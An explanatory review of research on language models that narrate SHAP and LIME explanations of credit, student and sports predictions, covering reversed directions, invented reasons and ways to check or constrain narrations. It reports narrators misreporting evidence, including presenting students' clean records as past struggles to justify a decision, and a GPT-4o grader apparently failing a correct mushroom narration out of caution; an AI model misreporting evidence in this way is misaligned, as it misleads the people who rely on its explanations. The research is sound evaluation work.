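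A 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and had no earlier default on file wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% risk of default, and phi-2 correctly described the risk as high but gave mostly wrong reasons for it.

| Feature | Attribution | Narration |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.1179 | Raised the risk (correct) |
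| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | Raised the risk (reversed) |
| Income | −0.0569 | Raised the risk (reversed) |
| Age | −0.0092 | Raised the risk (reversed) |

Phi-2 reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named. It left out the loan amount, which equalled the applicant's annual income and contributed almost three times as much as the next largest factor. It named age, which appeared among the applicant's details but was not one of the four drivers. It also called the venture purpose "a unique factor that sets this case apart", although that factor had lowered the predicted risk. The text was fluent and its overall verdict was right, and Pratama and Tseng think it would have passed a casual review.

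They connect the failure partly to instability in the attributions. To measure this separately, they calculated each feature's *sign stability*, the share of 100 applicants for whom its SHAP value had the more common sign. It was 0.79 for the loan as a share of income, 0.76 for the lender's internal loan grade, 0.63 for renting, 0.59 for the loan amount and 0.53 for income. They compare the figure for income to a coin flip, but accept that some of the variation is legitimate because the effect of income can depend on the size of the loan.

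Even without such interactions, a figure near 0.5 would not prove that the signs are unreliable. The sign for income depends on whether the applicant earns more or less than average, so a stable method could split the signs almost evenly. When sign stability is low, though, a narrator has to read the sign for each applicant and can't apply a general rule such as "income lowers the risk".

The disagreement between SHAP and LIME is better evidence of a weak source explanation. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Pratama and Tseng averaged the two sets of scores to choose the drivers. They concede that when the methods rank features differently, averaging produces a third ranking that neither method supports. Applicants they grouped as similar also received very different attributions.

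Because of this instability, the drivers may not have described the credit model correctly. But the instability does not explain why phi-2 contradicted them, since the prompt stated the direction of every driver it listed. Pratama and Tseng also suggest that phi-2 relied on general beliefs about lending, which would explain the reversals more directly.

They state that one audited case gives no failure rate. The case was the worked example distributed with their software, not part of a random sample, and they propose scoring several hundred narrations to measure how often such errors occur. The case does disprove the claim in an earlier draft of their paper that the narrations "accurately reflect the underlying feature contributions". Phi-2 is also much smaller and older than most narrators in the other studies, so its performance is weak evidence of how a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6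 would perform. The reversals are harder to dismiss as a fault of 2023 models, because Ministral 14B, released two years later, misdescribed more than half of the features that counted in people's favour in the same way.

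## Why do narrators contradict the evidence or add reasons of their own?

In the November 2026 study, most of the direction errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for refusal. Random slips would affect favourable and unfavourable features alike, so this points to a systematic cause. A language model learns a great deal about loans, schools and football from its training text. When this general knowledge disagrees with the table in its prompt, the narrator sometimes writes what is usually true instead of what the table shows. Phi-2's reversed directions in the credit audit fit this pattern. Many prompts also include an instruction to explain why each feature mattered, and the narrator can only do that from general knowledge.

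### The reversed-input experiment

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues created such disagreements on purpose by altering each of their 60 SHAP tables before the narrator received it. They left the sizes of the four SHAP values in place, but reversed the order of the features and flipped every feature's sign. Each feature kept its own value, average and description. The same changes would alter the bank's table as follows.

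| Position | Original table | Reversed table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan amount +0.24 | Income +0.24 |
| 2 | Credit history +0.12 | Renting −0.12 |
| 3 | Renting +0.08 | Credit history −0.08 |
| 4 | Income −0.05 | Loan amount −0.05 |

In the reversed table, borrowing three times the average amount lowers the risk. According to some of the football tables, scoring five goals lowers a team's chance of winning the man of the match award.

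The narrators received the usual long prompt, and the researchers compared the narrations with the original tables. A narrator that copied every sign from the reversed table would score zero for sign agreement. Ordinary copying errors would raise the score to about 4% at most, because a sign miscopied from the reversed table matches the original.

| Narrator | Usual share of wrong signs | Signs matching the original table after the reversal |
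|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

For credit applicants, all four narrators restored even more signs, from 21% for Mistral Large to 40% for Llama 3. They still followed the reversed table most of the time, and they almost never restored the original order of the features. General knowledge may help less with order. Most people know that failing classes is a bad sign for a student, but not whether past failures matter more than absences.

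To find out which signs the narrators restored, the researchers pooled 320 narrations about students, covering 20 students, four narrators and four runs. The error rate was highest for the number of past class failures. The researchers suggest that it is harder to explain why past failures would help a student than to justify the other reversed signs. An active social life, for example, could plausibly help or harm someone's grades. A narrator can therefore make an odd sign sound sensible by inventing a reason for it, and may be more likely to change the sign when a plausible reason is hard to find.

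Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues describe this analysis as a first plausibility check and call for more thorough research. They warn that the intuitive direction of the changes proves little, since undoing a reversal always restores the original sign, which is usually the sensible one. The difference between features is better evidence.

Another possible explanation for the experiment's result is that narrators restored signs to make the table fit the prediction, without using any knowledge of lending. The prompt still stated the original prediction, which the reversed table no longer supported. For the bank's applicant, the reversed values add up to −0.01, which would leave the risk close to the average of 22%, but the prompt would still give it as 61%.

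*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* found both kinds of error with unaltered SHAP tables. In its employee data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the person's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases and added the reason that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". In the credit data, three values sounded bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". These values accounted for 43% of the wrong directions in that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

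In the student data, narrators distorted facts to fit a decision. The study assigned remedial classes to any student with a predicted risk of failing of at least 10%, so many of these students were likely to pass. For a third of them, all three features in the prompt pointed towards passing. Ministral 14B and the newer Mistral Large presented some of these strengths as risks. Students who had never failed a class were told that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". General knowledge wouldn't lead a model to treat a clean record as a bad sign, so the distortion here came from having to justify the decision.

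### Conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge

Researchers have studied the same problem in question answering and programming. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on code generation, defines a model's *parametric knowledge* as the answer it gives when prompted with only the question. A knowledge conflict arises when the prompt also contains information that contradicts this answer. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did not test what their narrators would predict without a SHAP table. A more direct test would first have each narrator predict the direction of every feature's effect without the table, then compare its later errors with those predictions.

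*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the prompt and the model's general knowledge from conflicts between two parts of the prompt. The reversed tables can create both, because they contradict general knowledge and may also contradict the stated prediction.

How often a model keeps to its stored knowledge depends heavily on the evidence against it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in a passage, and models kept to their stored answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent passages that contradicted the stored answer, and models followed the passages 96% of the time. A SHAP table is more like the passage with a replaced name, since it gives a sign and a number with no supporting argument.

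The task also matters. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that all the models it tested did worse when they had to contradict their stored knowledge, except in tasks that required no knowledge. Models also relied more on stored knowledge when the information in the prompt was less plausible. Restating a SHAP table takes little knowledge of the world, but explaining why a feature mattered takes a lot, so asking for reasons may itself cause more reversed signs. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect something similar. But they tested the reversed tables only with the prompt that asks for reasons, so they couldn't measure the effect of asking.

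Newer models can also defer too easily to the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Sun et al., 2025) tested GPT-5.2 on questions that it should have answered from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction. A narrator is supposed to defer to its prompt, so this tendency would help with sensible-looking tables. The risk of unfaithful narration is greatest with implausible tables, which are also the most likely to reveal a defect in the prediction model.

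Changing the language model's internals is not yet a dependable solution. Yu and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, push a model towards information in the prompt, while others push it towards stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* cites later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer a model reliably.

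### Where added reasons come from

Narrators add reasons largely because developers ask for them. Martens and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. A later version of their prompt asks for an interpretation of each feature's direction and adds: "Try to introduce external knowledge that you might have." A narrator that obeys will go beyond the SHAP table even if it reports every number correctly. For the bank's applicant, it might write:

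> A credit history of only 2 years, against an average of 6, raised the predicted risk by 12 points because it gave little evidence of reliable repayment. A longer history would have lowered the predicted risk.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The history is 2 years and the average is 6 | Both numbers are in the table |
| It raised the predicted risk by 12 points | The SHAP value is +0.12 |
| A longer history would have lowered the risk | Not in the table, but the bank can test it by changing the input |
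| The model had little evidence of reliable repayment | An added reason, which neither the table nor such a test can confirm |

The word "because" joins the supported claims to the unsupported ones, and a reader can't tell which claims the evidence supports. The added reason also makes the bank's model sound like a loan officer weighing evidence, when it may be a collection of decision trees.

General knowledge can supply a reason for almost any feature to raise or lower a prediction. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* prints several narrations of the same credit decision, about a 22-year-old renter whom the credit model rated a good risk. With one prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote that the applicant's young age "contributed to a higher risk classification". With another, it wrote that age had reduced the risk, "suggesting that younger applicants are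 viewed more favorably". Both claims sound reasonable, but they contradict each other. In the second narration, GPT-4.1 also wrote that renting had raised the risk, although renting and age had SHAP values with the same sign, which means they pushed the prediction in the same direction.

### Descriptions or narratives?

Supporters of added context argue that a list of contributions without reasons leaves readers to piece together a story themselves. Martens and colleagues point out that experts in finance and fraud detection already write stories by hand to accompany SHAP charts. They also cite research showing that non-experts find narratives easier to remember and quicker to process. The narrativity paper makes the stronger claim that a narrative explains why a prediction occurred, while a description only identifies what influenced it.

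The opposing view is that a narrator should report only what the explanation method found. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, uses a language model "solely to verbalize" importance scores, in order to prevent unfaithful explanations. Five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed objected that the narratives made assumptions that might not be correct, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts". Martens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say people also make assumptions when they turn an explanation into a story.

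The narrativity paper tries to measure the difference between the two styles. Besides cause-effect mechanisms, it expects a narrative to have a continuous structure, fluency and a varied vocabulary. Seven automatic measures cover these four properties. They draw on *perplexity* (PPL), which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. One measure shuffles the sentences and calculates how much the perplexity rises:

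$$\text{continuous structure rate}=\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}}-\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

Shuffling should disrupt a story more than a list. In the paper's example, shuffling raises perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89 for the narrative (a relative increase of 0.52) and from 4.65 to 6.49 for the description (a relative increase of 0.40).

Another measure covers cause and effect, the property at the centre of the dispute:

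$$\text{cause-effect score}=\frac{r}{\text{CER}^2}$$

CER is the number of causal markers, such as "because" and "therefore", divided by the number of words. The value *r*, between 0 and 1, is lower when the text becomes predictable more quickly as sentences accumulate. A lower score means a stronger narrative.

The paper compared seven ways of generating explanations, using 30 predictions from each of six datasets. The prompt from Martens and colleagues produced texts that were the most narrative on average, with or without extra rules about narrative style. A template system and the original version of Explingo ranked lowest, partly because both write a single sentence. Six of the seven measures need several sentences, and the paper gave systems without a result the lowest rank. When the researchers split the template text into several sentences, it differed significantly from the texts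 produced with the original Martens prompt only on the fluency measure. With only six datasets, though, the statistical test could detect only large differences.

The cause-effect measure showed no significant difference between any two systems. It also counts causal words without checking whether they introduce a cause. The paper includes a deliberately empty text, with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands", to show that such a text can score well on older measures. That text has seven causal markers in 64 words, so its cause-effect score must be below 84, whatever the value of *r*. Lower scores are better, and the paper's own example of a good narrative scores 223.

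The evaluation included no human readers and no check of the texts against the SHAP values. It therefore supports the claim that prompts can produce more story-like text, but not the claim that such text explains why the model made its prediction.

The example narrative also suggests a compromise, in which the text flows well without inventing causes. It links the features with phrases such as "against this starting point" and gives almost no reasons from outside the SHAP table. But the story form still adds a false claim, that the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount. SHAP averages over every order of the features, so it shows nothing about where the model starts.

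Another compromise is to take the context from documents instead of the language model's memory. The clinical system *NEURON* grounds its narratives in retrieved text. On criteria designed to reflect human needs, its narratives scored 0.81 overall, and the raw SHAP output scored 0.56. For helping the reader make sense of the prediction, the scores were 0.79 and 0.27. The comparison doesn't include a plain prose description of the SHAP values, so the benefit could come from the prose rather than the added context.

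### Labelling what the narrator adds

A narrator could keep its general knowledge but label it. For the bank's applicant, it might write:

> The 2-year credit history raised the predicted risk by 12 points. Lenders often see a short history as weak evidence of reliable repayment, but the explanation does not show whether this is why the predicted risk rose.

The closest test of this approach used data from phones and wearable devices instead of SHAP tables. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, had three small language models explain days when a student was less active, slept less or felt worse than usual. In one prompt, they asked only what might have caused the change. In the other, they told the model to keep to the evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty. A language model then checked each of the 14,922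 explanations for 16 kinds of unsupported claim.

The stricter prompt reduced the average share of these problems by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. In one dataset, it fell from 16.8% to 9.8%. The reduction ranged from about 60% for GPT-5-nano to between 6% and 18% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Because the prompt combined several instructions, the experiment can't show how much separating observation from inference contributed.

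Cautious wording alone did not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" is still unsupported if the data contains no evidence of stress. Giving the models more data did not reliably help either, because it sometimes gave them more material for a plausible story. A narrator that receives an applicant's full profile along with the SHAP values could likewise use the profile to produce plausible but unsupported reasons.

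Labels also don't help with reversed directions, because the narrator presents those as findings from the table. The narrator needs an acceptable way to report a surprising result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found one when describing a German applicant whose "critical" credit history had counted in the applicant's favour. It kept the direction and added, from its prompt, that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same kind of history. A reader with the prompt can check that figure, but it doesn't explain why the credit model counts such a history in an applicant's favour.

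## How can a narration be checked against the explanation automatically?

Careful prompts reduce a narrator's errors but don't rule them out. Phi-2 reversed three directions in the credit audit despite a tightly restricted prompt, and Pratama and Tseng conclude that developers must verify the finished narration. A bank that refuses thousands of applications can't do this by hand, so researchers have automated it. The most exact method turns the narration back into a table and compares that table with the original.

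### Turning the text back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give the narration to a second language model, the *extraction model*, along with a description of the dataset and the names and descriptions of all the prediction model's input features. They don't give it the SHAP values, so it can't copy the right answers. For each feature it finds in the narration, it returns a rank, a direction, a value and a one-sentence summary of any reason the narration adds. It leaves the value or the reason blank if the narration doesn't give one. The narrator must describe every contribution relative to the same outcome, because a feature that raises the chance of default lowers the chance of repayment.

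Ordinary code then compares each extracted item with the source explanation. Suppose the narrator writes this about the loan applicant:

> The model predicts a 61% risk of default. The loan amount of 30,000 raised the risk most, followed by the applicant's housing and then the credit history of 2 years. An income of 84,000 raised it slightly.

| Feature | Rank in text | True rank | Direction in text | True direction | Value in text | True value |
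|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 1 | 1 | + | + | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Housing | 2 | 3 | + | + | blank | renting |
| Credit history | 3 | 2 | + | + | 2 years | 2 years |
| Income | 4 | 4 | + | − | 84,000 | 48,000 |

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use the same formula for rank, sign and value agreement:

$$A_{2024}=\frac{\sum_{x_j\neq\varnothing}\delta(x_j,x_j^*)}{n-\sum_{x_j=\varnothing}1}$$

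Here *x* is the extracted item for feature *j*, *x\** is the true one, and ∅ is a blank. The function δ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and *n* is the number of features. The formula divides the number of matches by the number of items the text states. Rank agreement is 2/4, sign agreement is 3/4, and value agreement is 2/3 because the blank for housing isn't counted.

He and Martens count a blank as correct instead. For *M* narrations with *n* features each, their formula is

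$$A_{2026}=\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_{ij}=\varnothing\\ \delta(x_{ij},x_{ij}^*) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the 2026 formula, the same narration has a value agreement of 3/4. Neither formula penalises a narrator for writing "many absences" instead of a number, but the 2026 formula rewards it. A narration that states one value and gets it wrong scores 0% under the 2024 formula and 75% under the 2026 one. A narration that states no values gets no score under the 2024 formula and 100% under the 2026 one.

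*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* uses the 2024 formula again, but its value score also covers features outside the top three, so the value scores from these three studies are not comparable. The paper also checks whether each main feature appears in the text and whether the narration states the predicted probability correctly. Only Ministral 14B got the probability wrong, in about a tenth of its narrations about employees.

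Rank agreement exaggerates ordering errors, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest an alternative, Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of features are in the right order. In the faulty loan narration, five of the six pairs are in the right order, although rank agreement is only 50%. If a narrator moves the last of eight features to the front, 21 of the 28 pairs are still in order.

For counterfactuals, the check compares the original and changed values. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures the share of features that the model reports correctly and the share of explanations with no mistakes. An explanation with one mistake in four features scores 75% on the first measure and zero on the second. The model returns the original and changed values in a structured form, which makes them easy to compare but leaves the surrounding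 sentences unchecked.

### How reliable is the extraction?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the extraction model, GPT-4o, in two ways. They first shuffled the SHAP values among the features in 60 tables and had GPT-4o narrate the results. Nearly all of these texts should contain errors of rank or direction when compared with the original tables, and the check flagged all 60. In the second test, the check flagged eight of 60 narrations that the researchers had written themselves, and one of those flags was a false alarm. The researchers assumed that the other 52 narrations were correct because the check had missed no errors in the first test, so it had wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct narrations.

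The first result has two weaknesses. Even a perfect score on 60 texts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. Shuffling also tends to produce several errors at once, and the check only had to detect one of them, so a narration with a single reversed direction is a harder test.

He and Martens later found extraction mistakes with all five language models they tried. The mistakes they studied were false alarms, many of them caused by vague wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread the ranking in one football narration, which listed its four features in the correct order but said that possession "only slightly" improved the team's chances and that attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost. The problem disappeared when the narrator called possession the "second most impactful" factor and numbered the others too. Extraction also varies between runs. One extraction found 31 faulty texts among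 100 narrations, and another found 30 among the same 100.

To reduce these mistakes, He and Martens had five language models extract the claims independently and took a majority vote on each item. A vote helps when one model misreads a clear sentence, but if the wording is ambiguous, all five extractions may be unreliable.

He and Martens deliberately left out the opposite mistake, in which a faulty narration passes, because checking every unflagged text by hand was impractical. They relied instead on the earlier result of 60 out of 60. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* cites the same result but adds better evidence of its own. Its extraction model came from a company that had made none of the narrators, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. The researchers compared 100 randomly chosen extractions with the narrations and found 94 completely correct. The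 other six contained three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of top features and one missed probability.

Small error rates in the check matter more as narrators improve. Suppose 8 of 100 narrations are faulty and the check catches them all. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 53, it will also flag about two correct narrations, so roughly one warning in six is false. That is tolerable if a person reviews the flagged narrations, but a system that revises them automatically may damage the correct ones.

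### Three cheaper rules

A developer can skip the full comparison and apply three rules:

1. Every feature that the narration gives as a reason appears in the source explanation.
2. Every stated direction matches the sign in the source explanation.
3. The narration names the feature with the largest contribution.

The first two rules correspond to Pratama and Tseng's audit, which checks membership and sign. Phi-2's narration fails all three rules, because it gave the applicant's age as a reason, reversed three directions and left out the loan amount. The faulty loan narration fails only the second rule, and none of the rules detect its swapped ranks or the income of 84,000.

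Checking the first and third rules takes little more than a search for feature names, but such a search can wrongly flag a statement that the model ignored a feature. Outside the student data, 45 of the 46 mentions of protected attributes in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* were disclaimers of this kind, such as that race played no role, and a search for attribute names alone would flag them all. The first rule must also refer to the source explanation rather than the whole prompt, because phi-2's prompt contained the applicant's age.

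Checking which factors a narration names, but not the direction of their effects, is risky. *RaX-Crash* (2025), a paper on predicting injury severity in traffic crashes, counts a text as aligned if it names at least two of the top three SHAP features. Phi-2's narration named two of the top three drivers, renting and the venture purpose, so it would have passed this check despite failing all three rules.

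*NEURON* weights features by the size of their contributions, which makes omissions easier to judge. The absolute values of the four contributions in the bank's table add up to 0.49. A narration that omits income covers 90% of this total, while one that omits the loan amount covers 51%. Counting the features equally would give 75% in both cases.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also give a language model the source explanation and the narration and ask it to grade the narration. Such an *LLM judge* is easy to set up and can assess qualities that a table doesn't record, such as tone. The drawback is that the model both reads the text and decides whether it is correct, whereas in the extraction method, code makes that decision.

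In Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues, GPT-4o scores a narration's accuracy as 0 or 1, its completeness from 0 to 2, and how well its style matches the user's sample narrations from 0 to 4. A formula based on word count scores conciseness. To test the accuracy grade, the researchers wrote 50 narrations. Thirty-four were accurate, though some of these approximated or omitted values. Eight contained wrong values, and eight contained wrong directions.

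Zytek and colleagues first asked GPT-4o only how accurate the information was. The model regularly overlooked a reversed direction if the values were right, and it rejected accurate texts that omitted some values. They then added an instruction for each problem and asked the model to reason step by step. With the final prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 48 of the 50 texts. Its two errors were accepting one of the 16 faulty narrations and rejecting one of the 34 accurate ones.

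This 96% is probably optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the prompt on the same 50 texts until agreement reached at least 95%. On new narrations, the grader gave zero for accuracy to every narration in one set about malware in PDF files, possibly because they used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the grader had no averages to compare with. It also failed a correct narration stating that a mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about a dangerous subject. The grader's general knowledge may also have affected the score, as a narrator's does when it reverses a surprising sign. A grader with the same assumptions as the narrator could also approve a false statement because it sounds right.

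Zytek and colleagues scale each of the four grades to a maximum of 4 and add them up, so an inaccurate narration can still score 12 out of 16 if it is complete, concise and in the right style. A system that uses the grades to block bad narrations should therefore set a separate minimum for accuracy.

A judge given more specific instructions can catch more kinds of error. The reviewer in the system by Musicco and colleagues checks whether a narration keeps the direction and relative size of each contribution. It also checks whether the narration describes the model's behaviour without making claims about diagnosis or causes, which the agreement scores don't cover. In one example, the reviewer found reversed directions in the first draft of an explanation for a stroke patient and sent it back. This shows that such a reviewer can work, but one example isn't enough to estimate its error rate.

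Judges are much less useful for checking faithfulness to the model. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the output of five explanation methods on eight qualities, including how closely it reflected the model's real reasoning. For SHAP and LIME, they compared these faithfulness ratings with a test that removes the most important features first and measures how far the prediction changes. The ratings were almost unrelated to the test results (correlation −0.13).

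GPT-5.4's ratings correlated far better with those of 48 people, at 0.69. This is weak evidence that its ratings measure faithfulness, since Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings measure plausibility. The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variance in the faithfulness ratings. Because the prompt named the method, GPT-5.4 may have been rating the method's reputation.

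### Why quality scores are no substitute

If a quality score measures faithfulness, it should fall sharply when the narrator receives no source explanation. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (January 2026) tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They generated 660 narrations with different forecasting models, language models and prompts. Some narrators received SHAP values, some received LIME values, and others received only the forecast, the input features and the forecasting model's past accuracy.

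Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each text from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The scoring method weights each possible score by the probability that the judge assigns to it:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\cdot P(i)$$

A judge that gives 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 therefore produces a score of 4.4. The average scores for the three machine-learning models were as follows.

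| Source explanation | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Supplying a source explanation made a significant difference only to relevance for experts, where it explained 2% of the variance, compared with 50% for the choice of language model. The judges' instructions defined accuracy as reporting the signs and approximate sizes of the attributions correctly, yet texts from a third group of narrators, which had no attributions to report, still scored 4.49 for accuracy.

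Lukassen and colleagues conclude that language models accurately report whatever information they receive. But the score would be the same if the judges had accepted sensible reasons drawn from general knowledge, such as higher demand for heating in winter. The study covers one household and only three forecast weeks, and general knowledge may be a poorer guide in less familiar subjects. Even so, a high score does not show that a narration is faithful to a source explanation, or even that it was based on one.

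*Quality Without Usefulness*, a follow-up by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), cites earlier evidence that LLM judges match people's conclusions about broad qualities but are weaker at verifying numbers. Similarity to a human-written text is no better as a test. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues converted narrations into vectors and measured how close each was to a human narration of the same prediction. Scores were usually about 0.93, where 1 means identical texts. Reversing the order and every sign in the SHAP table lowered the score by at most 0.011, because the narrations still mentioned the same features.

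### Why perplexity fails as a test of added reasons

The extraction model can list a narration's added reasons, but the source explanation has nothing to compare them with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore tried perplexity, on the theory that a language model would find an unreasonable statement harder to predict. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), where the language model gives each token a probability *p*, the formula is

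$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

A perplexity of 90 means the language model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 90 equally likely tokens. For Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

The perplexity check worked on isolated sentences. When the researchers rewrote 47 added reasons from narrations to make each less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. The check failed on reasons from complete narrations of the reversed SHAP tables, where narrators had to justify implausible directions. Perplexity should have risen for all four narrators, but it fell for Llama 3 and Mistral Large and showed no consistent change for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

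This probably happens because a narrator produces the most plausible justification it can, rather than just negating a sensible reason, so the result is as easy to predict as an ordinary reason. Perplexity also depends on spelling and unusual phrasing. The research team's reasons had higher perplexity than Mistral Large's, which made them appear less plausible. In a pilot experiment, He and Martens repeated the method, found only negligible differences between first drafts and revised texts, and dropped it.

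A better measure of plausibility would not show whether an added reason is true of the model. If the model had learned something strange, a conventional but false account of it would score higher than an accurate one.

### What the checks leave uncovered

When a narration adds reasons to the explanation, an automatic check can at most separate them from the rest of the text so that a person can review them or the system can label them.

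This method cannot check claims about how features interact. "The loan was too large for this income" combines two features, but the SHAP table gives each one a separate number, and the extraction model has no field for the combination. The extraction model also records the described strength of a contribution only as a rank, so the word "slightly" in the faulty narration goes unchecked.

These checks also take the table as correct, and none of them runs the prediction model, so they can't verify a claim about what would have changed the prediction. To verify such a claim, the bank would have to rerun its model on a changed input, which is essential when a narration gives advice.

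## How can narration errors be prevented or repaired?

Automatic checks find errors only after the narrator has made them, but a developer can also prevent some errors and make others less likely by limiting what the narrator may write. The strictest option is a fixed template with no language model, and the loosest is to let the model write freely and then check and revise the text.

### Fixed templates

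A template is a sentence with gaps that ordinary code fills from the source explanation. The bank could use this one for every feature:

> [Feature] ([value]) [raised/lowered] the predicted risk by [number] points.

The code uses the sign of each SHAP value to choose "raised" or "lowered", and orders the sentences by the size of the values. If the code is correct, the text can't contain a wrong rank, direction or value, or any added reasons.

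A template can still leave things out. *MorphoSHAP* adds up the Shapley values of all image regions that share a shape, drops every shape whose total counted against the predicted class, and describes at most three of the others. Under the same rule, the bank's applicant would not be told that their income lowered the risk. Such a fault is easy to repair, because changing the rule once corrects every later text.

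The drawback of rule-based texts is readability. They sound alike, and they can become very long when there is a lot to report. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes a program that explains a robot's behaviour from its records, and one of its explanations ran to 4,876 words. A language model's rewrites were shorter and clearer in the researchers' judgement.

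A language model can also help write the rules. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), Llama 3 70B wrote the rules from example texts, and the finished system ran without the model. A bank that worked this way could review each rule once instead of every letter.

Smoother wording may carry less information, though. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method identified the sentence that most influenced each answer. A template quoted that sentence, while GPT-4o mini reworded the same evidence as one concise sentence. GPT-5 mini then stood in for the reader and predicted the model's answer to another question about the passage. The template raised the share of exactly correct predictions by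 10 to 17 percentage points, but the rewrite raised it by only about 2. The rewrite may have lost detail by condensing the evidence. A row of a SHAP table contains less detail, so the gap could be smaller for the bank's applicant.

### Locked fields

A compromise is to let the language model write the sentences but not the facts. In SymGen, which Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, the model writes a reference wherever a value belongs, and a program then inserts the value from the data. For the loan applicant, a narrator could write:

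> The credit history of {history.value} {history.effect} the predicted risk by {history.points} points.

The program turns this into "The credit history of 2 years raised the predicted risk by 12 points." SymGen was designed for values, but it can also handle directions if the bank's software stores "raised" or "lowered" in a field.

If a model writes references to data fields and a program fills in the values, those values always come from the data, although the model can still refer to the wrong field. Three of the researchers who developed this method checked the references in 20 basketball reports and judged more than 99.5% of them correct. The references also let readers trace each number to its source, which cut their checking time by 20% in one study.

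The loss in quality depended on the task. Short biographies with locked fields resembled the reference texts about as closely as ordinary ones did, once the prompt included two examples. Basketball reports, which draw on far more data, resembled them less closely. In some settings, up to 4% of the texts had a gap where a reference to a field had failed.

The narrator still writes the words between the fields. It could write "Unfortunately, the income of 48,000 lowered the predicted risk", or claim in a sentence with no fields that renters are unreliable. The bank could reject any number or direction word outside a field, but such a rule would not catch every invented reason.

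Locked fields also don't guarantee that the narrator will mention a surprising fact. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists, some with altered life facts, and then answer questions using only the obituaries. It answered 72% of the questions correctly from obituaries with locked fields and 69% from ordinary ones. With two examples in the prompt, both figures were 79%.

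### Prompts and retrieved documents

Detailed prompts and sample narrations barely reduce readability, but any error can still occur. Mermigkis and colleagues told three open-weight models with 14 to 30 billion parameters to rely only on the data provided when writing narrations. The researchers labelled the narrations by hand and found errors in 22% to 41% of them, depending on the model.

Errors also depend on the choice of narrator. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker narrators, tended to present an applicant's checking account as the most important feature, regardless of its rank in the SHAP table. Filling in a template from the table would have prevented this error.

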